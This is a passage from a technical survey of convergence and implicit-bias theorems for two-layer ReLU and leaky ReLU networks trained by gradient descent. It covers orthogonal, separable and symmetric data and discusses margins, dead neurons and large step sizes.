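d(w_j·x_i)/dt = a_j r_i ‖x_i‖²/n if neuron j is active on x_i, and 0 otherwise.

A neuron that is inactive on a data point therefore stays inactive on it throughout training, so each data point must have a suitable neuron from the start. This is why a width of order ln n is necessary as well as sufficient.

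*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* proves that for orthogonal inputs, gradient flow started from small weights converges to the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights. If the inputs also have equal length, that solution uses one neuron direction for all the positive targets and another for all the negative targets, because sharing a neuron requires smaller weights overall than using separate ones.

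This stronger conclusion requires a much wider network than reaching zero loss does. A neuron that is inactive on a data point stays inactive on it, so a neuron can help fit all the positive targets at the end of training only if it was active on all of those points at the start. With 20 positive targets, a randomly initialized neuron meets this condition and has a positive output weight with probability 2⁻²¹, about one in two million.

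Dana and colleagues also work out how fast the loss falls for orthogonal inputs. Suppose one neuron fits n orthogonal unit inputs, all with target 1. Then a(w·x_i) = 1 for each input, so ‖w‖ = √n/a, and if the two layers are balanced, a² = √n. The loss's relative rate of decrease is of order a²/n, so it starts at order 1/n and rises to order 1/√n as the neuron grows. The loss stays almost flat for a time of order √n ln n and then drops within a time of order √n.

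If several neurons start active on separate groups of points, the loss drops once per group, starting with the groups that have the largest targets. Depending on how the groups are chosen, the final rate can be any power of n between 1/n and 1/√n. Dana and colleagues conjecture that random starting weights nearly always give a rate of order 1/√n, and their experiments with 1,000 to 2,000 orthogonal inputs are consistent with this.

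### Orthogonally separable data

A classification dataset is orthogonally separable if any two inputs with the same label have a positive dot product and any two with different labels have a negative one. In symbols, y_i y_k (x_i·x_k) > 0 for every pair. Despite the similar name, a dataset with two or more points cannot be both orthogonally separable and orthogonal, because orthogonal inputs have a dot product of zero.

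Orthogonally separable data can contain any number of points. In the plane, for example, all positive points can lie within 44° of (1, 0) and all negative points within 44° of (−1, 0). Orthogonal separability implies linear separability, because the vector w = y_1 x_1 satisfies y_i w·x_i > 0 for all i. The converse is false. The inputs (1, 0.1) with label +1 and (1, −0.1) with label −1 are linearly separable but not orthogonally separable, since they have opposite labels and a positive dot product, 0.99.

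Under this condition, the pushes on a neuron never conflict. With the logistic loss, a neuron with a positive output weight satisfies

d(w_j·x_k)/dt = (a_j/n) Σ_i |r_i| y_i (x_i·x_k), summed over the points on which it is active,

where r_i is minus the slope of the loss at f(x_i), as in the previous section. Every term has the sign of y_k. The neuron's dot product with every positive point therefore rises, and its dot product with every negative point falls. It ends up either active on all the positive points and no negative ones, or inactive on everything. The reverse holds for neurons with negative output weights.

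*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) reports that Phuong and Lampert, who studied such data in 2021, showed that neurons tend towards only two directions, the centres of the two classes, and that the loss then converges. But Phuong and Lampert assumed that the neurons do reach these directions, and did not bound the time it takes.

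Min and colleagues supply the missing step. If the loss is a sum over the n data points, alignment takes a time of order at most ln n/√μ, where μ is the smallest value of y_i y_k times the cosine of the angle between x_i and x_k. Afterwards the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t, provided each class has at least one active neuron. The hidden weights eventually concentrate on about two directions at most.

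The theorem requires extremely small starting weights, at most of order e^(−(n/√μ) ln n)/√m. For 100 data points with μ = 0.25, the exponential alone is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is smaller than any positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic. This condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary. Min and colleagues used ordinary Gaussian starting weights with a small variance in their experiments.

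*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) describes what the weights converge to. Once every active neuron responds to only one class, the network is linear on each class, and the neurons for one class train independently of those for the other. Results on linear networks then show that the neurons for the positive class converge to the direction u that maximises the smallest u·x_i over the positive points.

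The positive neurons usually end up pointing in a different direction from the one they first turned to. Suppose the positive inputs have length 1 and lie at 0°, 10° and 60° in the plane, and a negative input lies at 200°. Early alignment turns the positive neurons towards the sum of the positive inputs, at 23°. Much later, they approach 30°, halfway between the two outermost positive inputs.

As a result, the hidden-layer outputs for all inputs of one class end up on a single line, and the lines for different classes are perpendicular. This is a version of neural collapse, a pattern seen in the last layer of large trained networks, where the outputs for each class shrink to almost a single point. For more than two classes, the theorem needs extra assumptions about the starting weights and the data. With ten classes and inputs of equal length, the data assumption requires any two inputs of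 the same class to be within about 43° of each other, even in the most favourable arrangement. Min and colleagues believe that this assumption is an artefact of the proof.

### Correlated inputs and a one-neuron target

Strong correlations between inputs do not prevent convergence if the targets are simple enough. In 2023, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić studied regression where a single ReLU neuron with weights v generates the targets and every input lies within 45° of v. They proved that gradient flow from small weights reaches zero loss at any width, as long as some useful neuron is active at the start, and that the neurons end up pointing in the same direction.

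All the inputs are less than 90° apart, so the useful neurons become active on every data point and merge, as in the three-point example. The three inputs in that example also meet the condition on the angles, since they all lie within 42° of (0, 1). Whether one merged neuron can fit the data there depends on the targets. It can fit 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, but not 1, 0.1 and 1, so a condition on the inputs alone can't allow the first case and exclude the second.

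### Large and clustered datasets

Inputs can be nearly orthogonal only if there are few of them relative to the dimension, which is not the case in most real datasets. If n is greater than d, the inputs are linearly dependent. For inputs of length 1, this makes −1 an eigenvalue of C, so ‖C‖ is at least 1 and the assumption of Dana and colleagues fails. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so it violates the assumption regardless of what the images show. Clusters violate it even in small datasets, because k nearly identical inputs of length 1 make ‖C‖ at least about k − 1.

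Researchers usually describe these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. In 100 dimensions, the theorem for weakly correlated inputs typically covers fewer than five random points. When Dana and colleagues trained networks of about 39 neurons on random data in 100 dimensions, nearly all runs reached zero loss with up to 2,900 points, and almost none did with more than 3,100. Even beyond this threshold, the final loss was at most about 0.6% of the initial loss. The threshold grew in proportion to the dimension d, whereas the theorem only allows the number of points n to grow like √d. Dana and colleagues think a guarantee for n proportional to d is achievable but would require new proof techniques.

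That experiment used inputs with random directions, so it addresses the objection about size but not the one about clusters. Orthogonal separability allows tight clusters, as long as each class lies in one region and the regions point away from each other. Min and colleagues report that some simple real datasets approximately satisfy it, and that networks trained on them behave as the theorem predicts. The non-parallel condition may still hold for large datasets with several clusters per class, but its guarantee requires a very wide network whose hidden layer barely changes during training.

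A deeper limitation is that most of these narrow-network guarantees concern data that a linear model could also handle. Weakly correlated inputs are linearly independent, so linear regression fits any targets exactly. Orthogonally separable data have a linear classifier. If every input lies within 45° of v, the one-neuron target equals v·x on the whole training set. The theorems are still not trivial, because a ReLU network can get stuck on data that linear regression would fit, as the failure on two perpendicular inputs shows. But they don't explain how a network learns something that a linear model cannot.

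Dana and colleagues show that their proof still works if the dataset also contains the exact opposite of each input, because no neuron can be active on both x and −x. This allows up to 2d data points in d dimensions. For example, it covers the inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1, which no linear function without a constant can fit. If two inputs are not exactly opposite, a neuron can be active on both, and the proof fails.

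## Linearly separable data

Data are linearly separable if some plane through the origin has all the positive points on one side and all the negative points on the other. This assumption doesn't limit the number of data points or the angles between them. It guarantees zero hinge loss for leaky ReLU networks of any width with a fixed output layer. It is not enough for plain ReLU networks, because all the neurons can still be dead on the same data point.

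### The margin and the direction w*

Scaling up any vector that separates the data gives a vector w* with

y_i w*·x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

Every point then lies at least 1/‖w*‖ away from the separating plane. For the shortest such w*, 1/‖w*‖ is the margin γ of the dataset, which is different from the normalised margin of a network. For example, the inputs (0.9, 0.1) with label +1 and (0.9, −0.1) with label −1 are only 13° apart, but w* = (0, 10) separates them with a margin of 0.1. From here on, all inputs have length at most 1.

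As in the earlier argument about dead neurons, when a data point with positive loss updates neuron j, the component of the update along w* has the same sign as a_j. The other neurons can make the update smaller, or stop it once the point fits, but cannot reverse it. Whichever data point causes the update, neurons with positive output weights therefore move along w* and those with negative output weights along −w*.

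A leaky ReLU neuron has slope at least α everywhere, so it is never dead. The loss of a leaky ReLU network therefore has no bad stationary points on separable data.

### Bounding the number of updates

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, turn this into a bound on training time. Half of the m neurons have output weight v and the other half −v, and training changes only the input weights. Each step of stochastic gradient descent picks one data point (x, y). If y f(x) is at least 1, the hinge loss is zero there and nothing changes. Otherwise every neuron moves:

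w_j ← w_j + η a_j φ′(w_j·x) y x.

The proof adapts a classic argument for the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers. It compares the current weights with a fixed solution in which neuron j has weights s_j w*, where s_j is the sign of a_j. Let C be the sum of s_j w_j·w* over all neurons, and N² the sum of ‖w_j‖².

1. Each non-zero update raises C by ηv Σ_j φ′(w_j·x) y w*·x. Every slope is at least α and y w*·x is at least 1, so the increase is at least ηvαm.
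2. The same update changes N² by 2η y f(x) plus a term of at most η²v²m. The first part comes from φ′(z)z = φ(z). An update only happens if y f(x) < 1, so N² grows by at most 2η + η²v²m.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, C is at most N√m ‖w*‖.

If the weights start at zero, t updates therefore require

ηvαm·t ≤ √m ‖w*‖ √(t(2η + η²v²m)).

The left side grows like t and the right side only like √t, so the updates must stop. Solving for t gives

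t ≤ (‖w*‖²/α²)(1 + 2/(ηmv²)).

For a fixed v, the bound gets slightly smaller as the network gets wider. With v = 1/√m, the bound doesn't depend on the width. Starting weights of length up to R add terms to the bound, which are also independent of the width if R = v = 1/√m.

With a margin of 0.1, α = ½, η = 1 and v = 1/√m, the bound is 100 × 4 × 3 = 1,200 updates from zero weights, or 1,459 from starting weights of length up to 1/√m. These numbers are the same for 10 neurons and 10 million. A step size of η = 0.01 raises the first bound to 80,400, and as the step size grows, the bound falls toward 400. The bound counts updates, not draws of a data point. If training cycles through the data in order, every pass before the last contains at least one update, so 1,200 updates take at most 1,200 passes.

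The factor ‖w*‖² is unavoidable. Brutzkus and colleagues consider d orthogonal inputs of length 1, all labelled +1, for which ‖w*‖² = d. Some starting weights misclassify all of them, and an update on one input doesn't change any neuron's dot product with the others, so training from those weights needs at least d updates.

The argument also relies on fixed output weights. If a_j changed sign during training, updates to neuron j would start to undo its earlier progress. A single wrong label can also break the argument. If the same input appears with both labels, no w* exists, and updates on one of the two copies can lower C whichever direction the proof uses instead.

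### Why the proof fails for the ReLU

For a plain ReLU, α is zero and the bound above is infinite. The updates still stop, because every non-zero update involves at least one active neuron and so raises C by at least ηv. The same argument then gives a finite, though larger, bound. But the updates can stop while the loss on some data points is still positive, because a point on which every neuron is dead produces no update.

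Brutzkus and colleagues prove that the hinge loss of a ReLU network has such a local minimum for every separable dataset and every even width m. Their construction uses output weights of ±1 and a direction u that has a negative dot product with at least half of the inputs and is perpendicular to none. Neurons with output weight +1 have input weights cu + w*, and those with output weight −1 have cu − w*, where c is very large. On inputs with u·x > 0, all neurons are active, the cu terms cancel, and the network outputs m w*·x, which fits the label. On the remaining inputs, all neurons are inactive, so the network outputs 0 and the loss is 1. The mean loss is therefore at least ½, and small changes to the weights don't alter it.

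They also calculate the probability that training ends in a bad minimum when the data are d orthogonal inputs with label +1. With d = 1,000 and random starting weights, a network of 14 neurons gets stuck with a probability of at least 99%, whereas one of 36 neurons reaches zero loss with a probability of at least 99%.

Wang and colleagues add noise to the decision about which neurons to update, so that dead neurons can be updated too. Neuron j is updated if w_j·x + ε_j ≥ 0, where ε_j is Gaussian noise. The network's output is computed without this noise, so the updates still stop once every point has zero loss.

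Only neurons whose output weight a_j has the same sign as the label y receive noise, which keeps the second step of the proof valid. If a dead neuron moves, it contributes 2η y a_j w_j·x to the change in N². Since w_j·x is negative, this contribution is negative when a_j and y have the same sign, so N² grows no faster than before. If the signs differed, the contribution would be positive and the bound on N² would fail.

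If the starting weights are zero and all output weights are ±1/√m, the modified algorithm needs at most

m² ‖w*‖² (1 + 2/η)

non-zero updates. In the earlier example, this is 30,000 for 10 neurons and 3 million for 100. The bound grows with the width because the proof can only count on one neuron making progress in each update, whereas all m leaky ReLU neurons do.

Wang and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 20 neurons on 128-dimensional Gaussian data. The noisy algorithm fitted the data in every run. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often got stuck in the narrowest networks but succeeded more often as the width grew. Noise is therefore mainly useful for narrow networks, although without it no guarantee covers every starting point.

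### Logistic loss and large steps

The logistic loss is never exactly zero, so the updates never stop and counting them is no help. Separability instead provides an inequality between the gradient and the loss. For the exponential loss, which has the same size as its slope, adding up the components of all the pushes along ±w* gives

‖∇L‖ ≥ αγ‖a‖ L,

where a is the vector of output weights. A small gradient now implies a small loss, which is the link that was missing for general data. Under gradient flow, dL/dt is at most −(αγ‖a‖)²L², so the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t. The logistic loss obeys the same inequality with an extra factor of ½ once the network classifies every point correctly.

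*Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad, 2026) uses a general form of this inequality for networks with a smoothed leaky ReLU. It proves that versions of Adam and of RMSProp, a similar method, reach a loss of ε in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε).

Separability also permits very large steps. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, study the logistic loss with fixed output weights and gradient descent on the full dataset. A large step can overshoot and raise the loss, but it still makes progress along w*. They show that the average loss over the first t steps is at most of order

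(ln²(ηt) + η²)/(ηt),

for fixed data and activation, however large the step size η is. (The network is an average over neurons, and the actual step is ηm.) The loss may oscillate at first, but it must eventually drop below a threshold of order 1/η. After that it never rises again and falls at a rate of 1/(ηt).

Their condition on the activation is that it is continuously differentiable and that, for some α > 0,

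α ≤ |φ′(z)| ≤ 1 for every z.

Like the leak in the previous proof, the lower bound on the slope guarantees that every neuron always receives a gradient. The analysis also requires |φ(z) − zφ′(z)| to stay bounded and, for the results on the later phase, a slope that changes gradually. The ReLU violates the lower bound, and the leaky ReLU fails only because of its kink. The function ½z + ⅛ ln(1 + e^z), whose slope lies between 0.5 and 0.625, meets all the requirements.

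Larger steps prolong the oscillation but speed up the later phase. If T steps are available, choosing η proportional to T gives a final loss of order 1/T². Cai and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot achieve this on every separable dataset if the loss has to fall at every step. Their counterexample has two inputs with label +1,

(γ, √(1 − γ²)) and (γ, −½√(1 − γ²)), with γ below 0.1.

When the weights start at zero, the first step moves each neuron's weights along plus or minus the sum of these inputs. This sum has a negative dot product with the second input, so a large step misclassifies that input badly and raises the loss. If the steps are small enough to avoid this, the loss after t steps is at least of order 1/t.

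Cai and colleagues conjecture that neither separability nor the lower bound on the slope is necessary. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) has since analysed large steps for two ReLU neurons on one-dimensional data that are not separable. Large steps can also affect which separator training finds. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even for linear classifiers, large steps can leave the weights some distance from the direction with the largest margin for any finite training time.

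### Separable inputs and separable features

A network's hidden-layer outputs, often called features, can be linearly separable even if its inputs are not. Suppose (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have label +1, while (0, 1) and (0, −1) have label −1. No line separates the two classes. But if four ReLU neurons have these four points as their weight vectors, each input activates exactly one neuron. The features are then four perpendicular unit vectors, and the output weights (1, 1, −1, −1) separate them.

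Separability in feature space is a much weaker requirement. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) notes that for any two bounded classes a positive distance apart, some finite network with one hidden layer makes them separable with a margin. If the neurons have biases, this covers every finite dataset in which no input has both labels.

The proofs above need separable inputs because training changes the input weights. If the hidden layer were fixed, separable features would be enough, since training the output weights is a convex problem. When the hidden layer changes, so do the features, and a direction that separates them at one step may not separate them at the next. The features may well remain separable in practice. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons had separable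 features before training and after each of 100 passes through the data, in all five trials. But this was observed on particular data, and a proof would need to show that some direction separates the features throughout training.

### The triviality objection

A linear classifier is enough when a plane separates the data, so these theorems seem to avoid the problems for which people use neural networks. Brutzkus and colleagues concede that a network is unnecessary here. The perceptron needs at most ‖w*‖² updates, which is 100 in the earlier example, compared with 1,200 for the network. The solution their proof uses for comparison is also linear, since a pair of leaky ReLU neurons with weights w* and −w* and output weights v and −v computes v(1 + α) w*·x.

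One reply is that training the network is still a non-convex problem. Consider two leaky ReLU neurons with output weights 1 and −1, and one data point x of length 1 with label −1. The hinge loss is 1 if both neurons have weights x, and 2 + α if the second has weights −x instead. Halfway between these settings the loss is 2, which is more than their average loss of (3 + α)/2. For the ReLU, non-convexity is an obstacle to training, as the bad minima show, and *When Both Layers Learn* describes a landscape with many saddle points even when the target is linear. The reply is weaker for the leaky ReLU, because every stationary point is a global minimum.

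A better defence is that the theorem shows excess width to be harmless. For almost every set of 3,000 inputs with 784 coordinates, 8 neurons can fit any labels, so a wide network could fit the training data and still do badly on new data. Brutzkus and colleagues prove that training avoids this if the data come from a distribution with a positive margin. The final network depends only on the starting weights and the data points that caused an update. If there are at most M updates, the error rate on new data is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

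(8M/n) ln(n/δ).

With M = 1,459, ten million training examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 2.4% at any width. The guarantee needs far more data than their experiment used. In that experiment, networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons all learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using 3,000 images. For the ReLU algorithm with noise, M grows with the width, so the theory doesn't support the same conclusion there.

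### How common separable data are

The remaining defence is that real data are often separable, at least in high dimensions. To some extent this is true of any data. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) reviews a classic theorem by Cover, which counts how many of the 2^n ways to label n points are linearly separable. If every d of the points are linearly independent, the number is

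2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in the plane, this is 8 out of 16. For n = 2d it is always exactly half, and in high dimensions the share drops sharply from nearly all to almost none around this value.

Real labels depend on the inputs, which makes the data more likely to be linearly separable. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove that for Gaussian inputs, the number of points per dimension that remain separable increases with the strength of this dependence. Unequal classes also raise this threshold, from 2 to about 3.9 points per dimension if the labels are random but 90% are positive.

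However, data that are separable only because their dimension is high have a small margin. For n orthogonal inputs of length 1, ‖w*‖² is n whatever the labels are. The theorem still guarantees that training fits the labels, but M is larger than n and the bound on the error rate exceeds 100%.

The MNIST collection of handwritten digits offers better evidence because it has far more images than dimensions. Each pair of digits has more than 11,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so random labels would almost certainly not be separable. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, used linear programming to test every pair in the training set, allowing a bias, and found that 38 of the 45 are separable. The exceptions are 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 5–8, 4–9 and 7–9. No digit is separable from the other nine combined.

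Both Brutzkus et al. and Wang et al. used the pair 3–5 in their experiments. Their subsets of 4,000 and 2,000 images were separable, but the full training set of 11,552 is not. Hajnal tested only whether a separating plane exists and did not measure the margin, so the results don't show how many updates the theorem would allow.

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu et al., 2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of six large language models and reports that these learned features, when labelled, are often nearly linearly separable. But such activations can have at least as many dimensions as there are labelled examples, so Cover's theorem would predict much of this separability even for arbitrary labels. Using each model's best layer, the classifiers were about 99% accurate on new examples from one dataset but only 72% to 75% accurate on another.

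Separability also depends on the layer. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), features of the image classifier ResNet-50 became more separable with depth and with training. In a vision transformer, the early layers first gained separability and then lost some of it. Even when learned features are exactly separable, the theorems apply only to a new two-layer network trained on those features while they stay fixed. They do not cover the training of the earlier layers, which learned to produce these features from inputs that were not separable.

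## Symmetric data

A leaky ReLU network can fit linearly separable data in many ways, and separability alone does not determine which one training finds. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the data are also symmetric, gradient flow starting from small weights converges to a linear classifier, and that no network of the same width has a larger normalised margin than this classifier.

### Pairs of opposite points

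A dataset is symmetric if, for every labelled point (x, y), it also contains (−x, −y). If a plane through the origin separates the two classes, the dataset only needs to contain −x whenever it contains x, because x and −x lie on opposite sides of the plane and so must have opposite labels.

The running example in this section has four points. The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.2) have label +1, their negatives (−0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.2) have label −1, and the leaky ReLU has slope α = 0.5.

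Other analyses assume that the distribution is symmetric, rather than the dataset itself. A Gaussian centred at zero produces x and −x with equal probability, but a finite sample from it almost never contains both. Boursier and Flammarion relied on a symmetric distribution for large noisy datasets, where the alignment function G is only approximately linear. If the dataset consists of exact pairs of x and −x, G is exactly linear, even with only one pair. Some authors assume spherical symmetry, where the probability of an input depends only on its length. Lyu and colleagues cite an analysis by Pellegrini and Biroli that requires spherical symmetry and infinitely many data points to show that training leads to a linear classifier.

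Symmetries of the weights are a separate notion and require no structure in the data. They are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged, such as reordering the neurons or rescaling one neuron's input and output weights. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) shows that some ReLU networks have symmetries beyond these two. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* also uses the word "symmetric" for its model's parameters.

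### A linear alignment function

Early in training, neurons with small weights climb or descend G(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i y_i φ(w·x_i), as the section on early alignment derived. On general data, G has a kink wherever w crosses an activation boundary. On symmetric data, each pair contributes

φ(w·x) − φ(−w·x) = (1 + α) w·x,

where x is the positive point of the pair. One of the two terms has slope 1 and the other has slope α, whichever side of the boundary w is on, so the kinks cancel. Let μ be the average of y_i x_i over the dataset. Adding up the n/2 pairs gives

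G(w) = ((1 + α)/4) μ·w.

(The constant displayed in the paper is twice as large, which seems to be a slip. It would affect only the speed of alignment.)

Because G is linear, neurons can align to only two directions however many data points there are, as with the large noisy datasets. Here, these are the directions of μ and −μ. A linear G also has no saddle points that could slow the neurons down.

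In the example, μ = (0.7, 0.2), which points at about +16°. This direction classifies all four points correctly, with a margin of 0.52. The linear separator with the largest margin, 0.63, points along (4, −1), at about −14°. The neurons therefore first turn towards a direction 30° away from the one with the largest margin. The average μ gives both positive inputs equal weight, so the longer one, (0.8, 0.6), has too much influence on its direction.

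The cancellation also works for other activations. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses the term "even-linear" for activations whose odd part, ½(φ(z) − φ(−z)), is a line through the origin. Examples are SiLU, softplus (a smoothed ReLU) and the ReLU itself. Pairs of opposite points make G linear for every even-linear activation. However, the rest of the proof uses the property φ(cz) = cφ(z), which fails for SiLU and softplus, and a positive slope everywhere, which the ReLU lacks.

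### Why the best network is linear

From here on, w* is the unit-length max-margin linear separator, and γ is its margin, the smallest value of y_i w*·x_i. Lyu and colleagues prove that on separable, symmetric data, every leaky ReLU network with the largest possible normalised margin computes a multiple of w*·x.

The proof replaces an arbitrary network f with a linear one that is at least as good. Let A² be the sum of all the a_j². The new network has two active neurons, with weights (a′, w′) and (−a′, −w′), where

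a′ = A/√2 and w′ = (a_1 w_1 + … + a_m w_m)/(√2 A).

Its output is (1 + α) a′ w′·x, which equals ½(f(x) − f(−x)). The new margin at any training point x_i is therefore the average of f's margins at x_i and −x_i, so it is at least as large as the smallest margin of f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared norm of the new weights is at most that of the old ones, so the normalised margin has not decreased.

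If f already had the largest normalised margin, neither step can have gained anything. Equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz step requires every w_j to equal a_j c for a single vector c. Equality of the margins requires f(x_i) = −f(−x_i) at some data point, which is possible only if the positive and the negative output weights have the same sum of squares. A network with both properties is linear. The best choice of c is w*, and if the weights have total length 1, the network computes

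f(x) = ((1 + α)/4) w*·x.

In the example, the largest normalised margin is 0.375 × 0.63, or about 0.24, and the neurons must be split evenly between the two directions to reach it. If they all pointed along w* with positive output weights, the network would compute ½φ(w*·x). The decision boundary would be the same, but φ has a slope of only α on the negative points, so the normalised margin would drop to αγ/2, or about 0.16.

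### The convergence theorem

Lyu and colleagues prove that training finds this network under the following assumptions. They train both layers with gradient flow on the logistic loss, starting from independent Gaussian weights multiplied by a scale σ. They assume that the data are separable and symmetric and meet two regularity conditions, which the next section explains. If the network has m ≥ 2 neurons, then with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the random initial weights, the weights converge in direction for every sufficiently small σ, and the limiting network computes ((1 + α)/4) w*·x.

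The general theorem on the late phase of training is not enough here, because it guarantees only a KKT direction, which may not maximise the margin. If the data are the inputs (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) with label +1 and their negatives with label −1, the maximum-margin ReLU network is linear, with w* = (1, 0) and a normalised margin of 0.25. Another KKT direction has two positive neurons along (1, 1) and (1, −1) and one negative neuron along (−1, 0). Its normalised margin is only 0.207, and its decision boundary bends around the negative points. Lyu and colleagues construct similar examples for every leaky ReLU slope below 1.

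For a ReLU network on orthogonally separable data, Lyu and colleagues also show that every KKT direction gives the same function and has the largest margin, so proving that the margin is optimal doesn't require following the training path. But on symmetric data, the proof has to show that training avoids the bad KKT directions, which it does in three phases.

### Phase one: power iteration near zero

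While the weights are small, the equations of motion for each neuron are

dw_j/dt = a_j v and da_j/dt = v·w_j, with v = ((1 + α)/4) μ.

They are linear and have an explicit solution. Let μ̄ be the unit vector in the direction of μ and let λ = ‖v‖, which is 0.273 in the example. Then:

- (w_j·μ̄ + a_j)/2 grows like e^(λt);
- (w_j·μ̄ − a_j)/2 shrinks like e^(−λt);
- the part of w_j perpendicular to μ does not change.

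Lyu and colleagues compare this to power iteration, a method that finds the leading eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The growing component soon becomes much larger than the others, so w_j points along μ̄ or −μ̄ and |a_j| nearly equals ‖w_j‖.

Suppose a neuron in the example starts with w = (0, 0.001) and a = 0.001, so it points straight up, 74° away from μ. At about time 17, the growing component is 100 times its initial size. The neuron then points within 1° of μ but still adds less than 0.004 to the output at any data point.

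The direction in which a neuron turns depends on the sign of w_j·μ̄ + a_j at the start. The theorem does not assume that |a_j| is at least ‖w_j‖, so an output weight can change sign in this phase. For example, a neuron that starts with w = 0.002 μ̄ and a = −0.001 ends up with a positive output weight. For Gaussian starting weights, both signs of w_j·μ̄ + a_j are equally likely. This sign is the same for all m neurons with probability 2 · 2^(−m) = 2^(−(m−1)), which is the only source of the theorem's failure probability.

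The linear equations are accurate only if the weights start much smaller than they are at the end of the phase. For the weights to reach order r/√m with a relative error of order r², Lyu and colleagues require each neuron's starting weights to be at most r³/√m. With r = 0.1 and 100 neurons, this limit is 0.0001.

### Phase two: a wide network that behaves like two neurons

At the end of phase one, neuron j has weights close to a_j = r b_j and w_j = r b_j μ̄, where b_j is a number fixed by the random draw. The neurons with positive b_j point along μ̄, and the others point along −μ̄. If each group has at least one member, the network is nearly equivalent to one with two neurons.

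Lyu and colleagues call such a copy an embedding. Suppose three neurons have b = 0.3, 0.4 and −0.5. The first two form the positive group, and the root of their summed squares is 0.5, so their weights are 0.6 and 0.8 times those of a single larger neuron. Each neuron's contribution to the output scales with the square of its weights, and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so together they compute exactly what the larger neuron would. Their gradients are also 0.6 and 0.8 times the larger neuron's gradient. So a copy that is exact at one moment stays exact throughout gradient flow, whatever the network's width, provided that the path of the flow is unique.

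The neurons' direction changes as the weights grow. At first, both positive inputs in the example push the neurons equally hard. But the longer input soon has the larger margin, where the logistic loss is flatter, so its push weakens. In the limit, the shorter input, (0.6, −0.2), and its negative account for about 94% of the weight in the combined push, which turns the neurons from +16° to −14°.

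On symmetric data, a network of two neurons, one with a positive and one with a negative output weight, has only three KKT directions that preserve these signs. In one, the neurons have equal size and point along w* and −w*. In the other two, which the proof has to rule out, one neuron is negligible and the output comes from the other.

The negative neuron cannot become negligible. If it did, the negative points would have smaller margins and dominate the gradient, because the positive neuron has slope 1 on the positive points but only α on the negative ones. The negative neuron has slope 1 on the negative points, so it would grow at a faster relative rate than the positive neuron and catch up. In the example, if the positive neuron points along w* with a = ‖w‖ = 3, its output is about 5.7 on the positive points and −2.8 on the negative ones, and the loss is 16 times as steep at the negative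 points. A tiny negative neuron along −w* then grows at a relative rate of 0.018, compared with 0.010 for the positive one.

### Phase three: exchanging the limits

Phase two describes training up to any fixed time as σ tends to zero, whereas the theorem concerns a fixed small σ and unlimited training time. This is the order-of-limits problem discussed earlier.

The limits σ → 0 and t → ∞ cannot be exchanged in general, because how small σ has to be may depend on t. If the neurons in a group drifted apart again with a gap of σe^t, the gap would vanish as σ → 0 at any fixed t, but it would eventually become large for any fixed σ. With σ = 10⁻⁸, it would reach 1 at t = 18.4, so a network close to a two-neuron network at t = 10 need not be close to one at the end of training.

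Lyu and colleagues close this gap with the local convergence theorem mentioned earlier, which holds for homogeneous networks in general. With this theorem, the two-neuron approximation only has to be accurate at a single moment in training.

The proof must first fix a time at which the two-neuron network is large enough and close enough to its final direction, with room to spare, and only then take σ so small that the full network also meets these requirements at that time. The local theorem covers all later times. The neurons may still separate slightly, but the limit has the largest margin, so by the earlier result it must be linear.

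### Three added points that make the margin suboptimal

Training can produce a linear classifier even when the data is not symmetric. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) assumes nearly orthogonal inputs instead. It also reports a result by Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson that applies to any separable data. They obtain a linear classifier if, from some time on, all neurons whose output weights have the same sign classify the training points the same way. It is unclear in advance when this will happen. Symmetric data makes it happen by merging the neurons into two groups.

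But without symmetry, a linear classifier may not be the best one. Lyu and colleagues prove that one can spoil any linearly separable dataset by adding three points, all with label +1:

- H w*, with H very large;
- ε w* + K w⊥, with ε small and K large;
- ε w* − K w⊥.

Here w⊥ is a unit vector perpendicular to w*. Gradient flow from small weights then converges to the function ½φ(w*·x), whose decision boundary is linear, although a network with a bent boundary would have a larger normalised margin. This happens at any width with probability at least 1 − 2^(−m). (The starting weights are balanced in this theorem, with a random sign for each output weight, and it excludes the case where all the signs are negative.)

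The first point is so large that it dominates the average μ, so every neuron turns towards w* or −w*. On symmetric data, the two groups of neurons grow at exactly the same rate, but this large positive point makes the positive neurons grow faster because it lies on their steep side and on the shallow side of the negative neurons.

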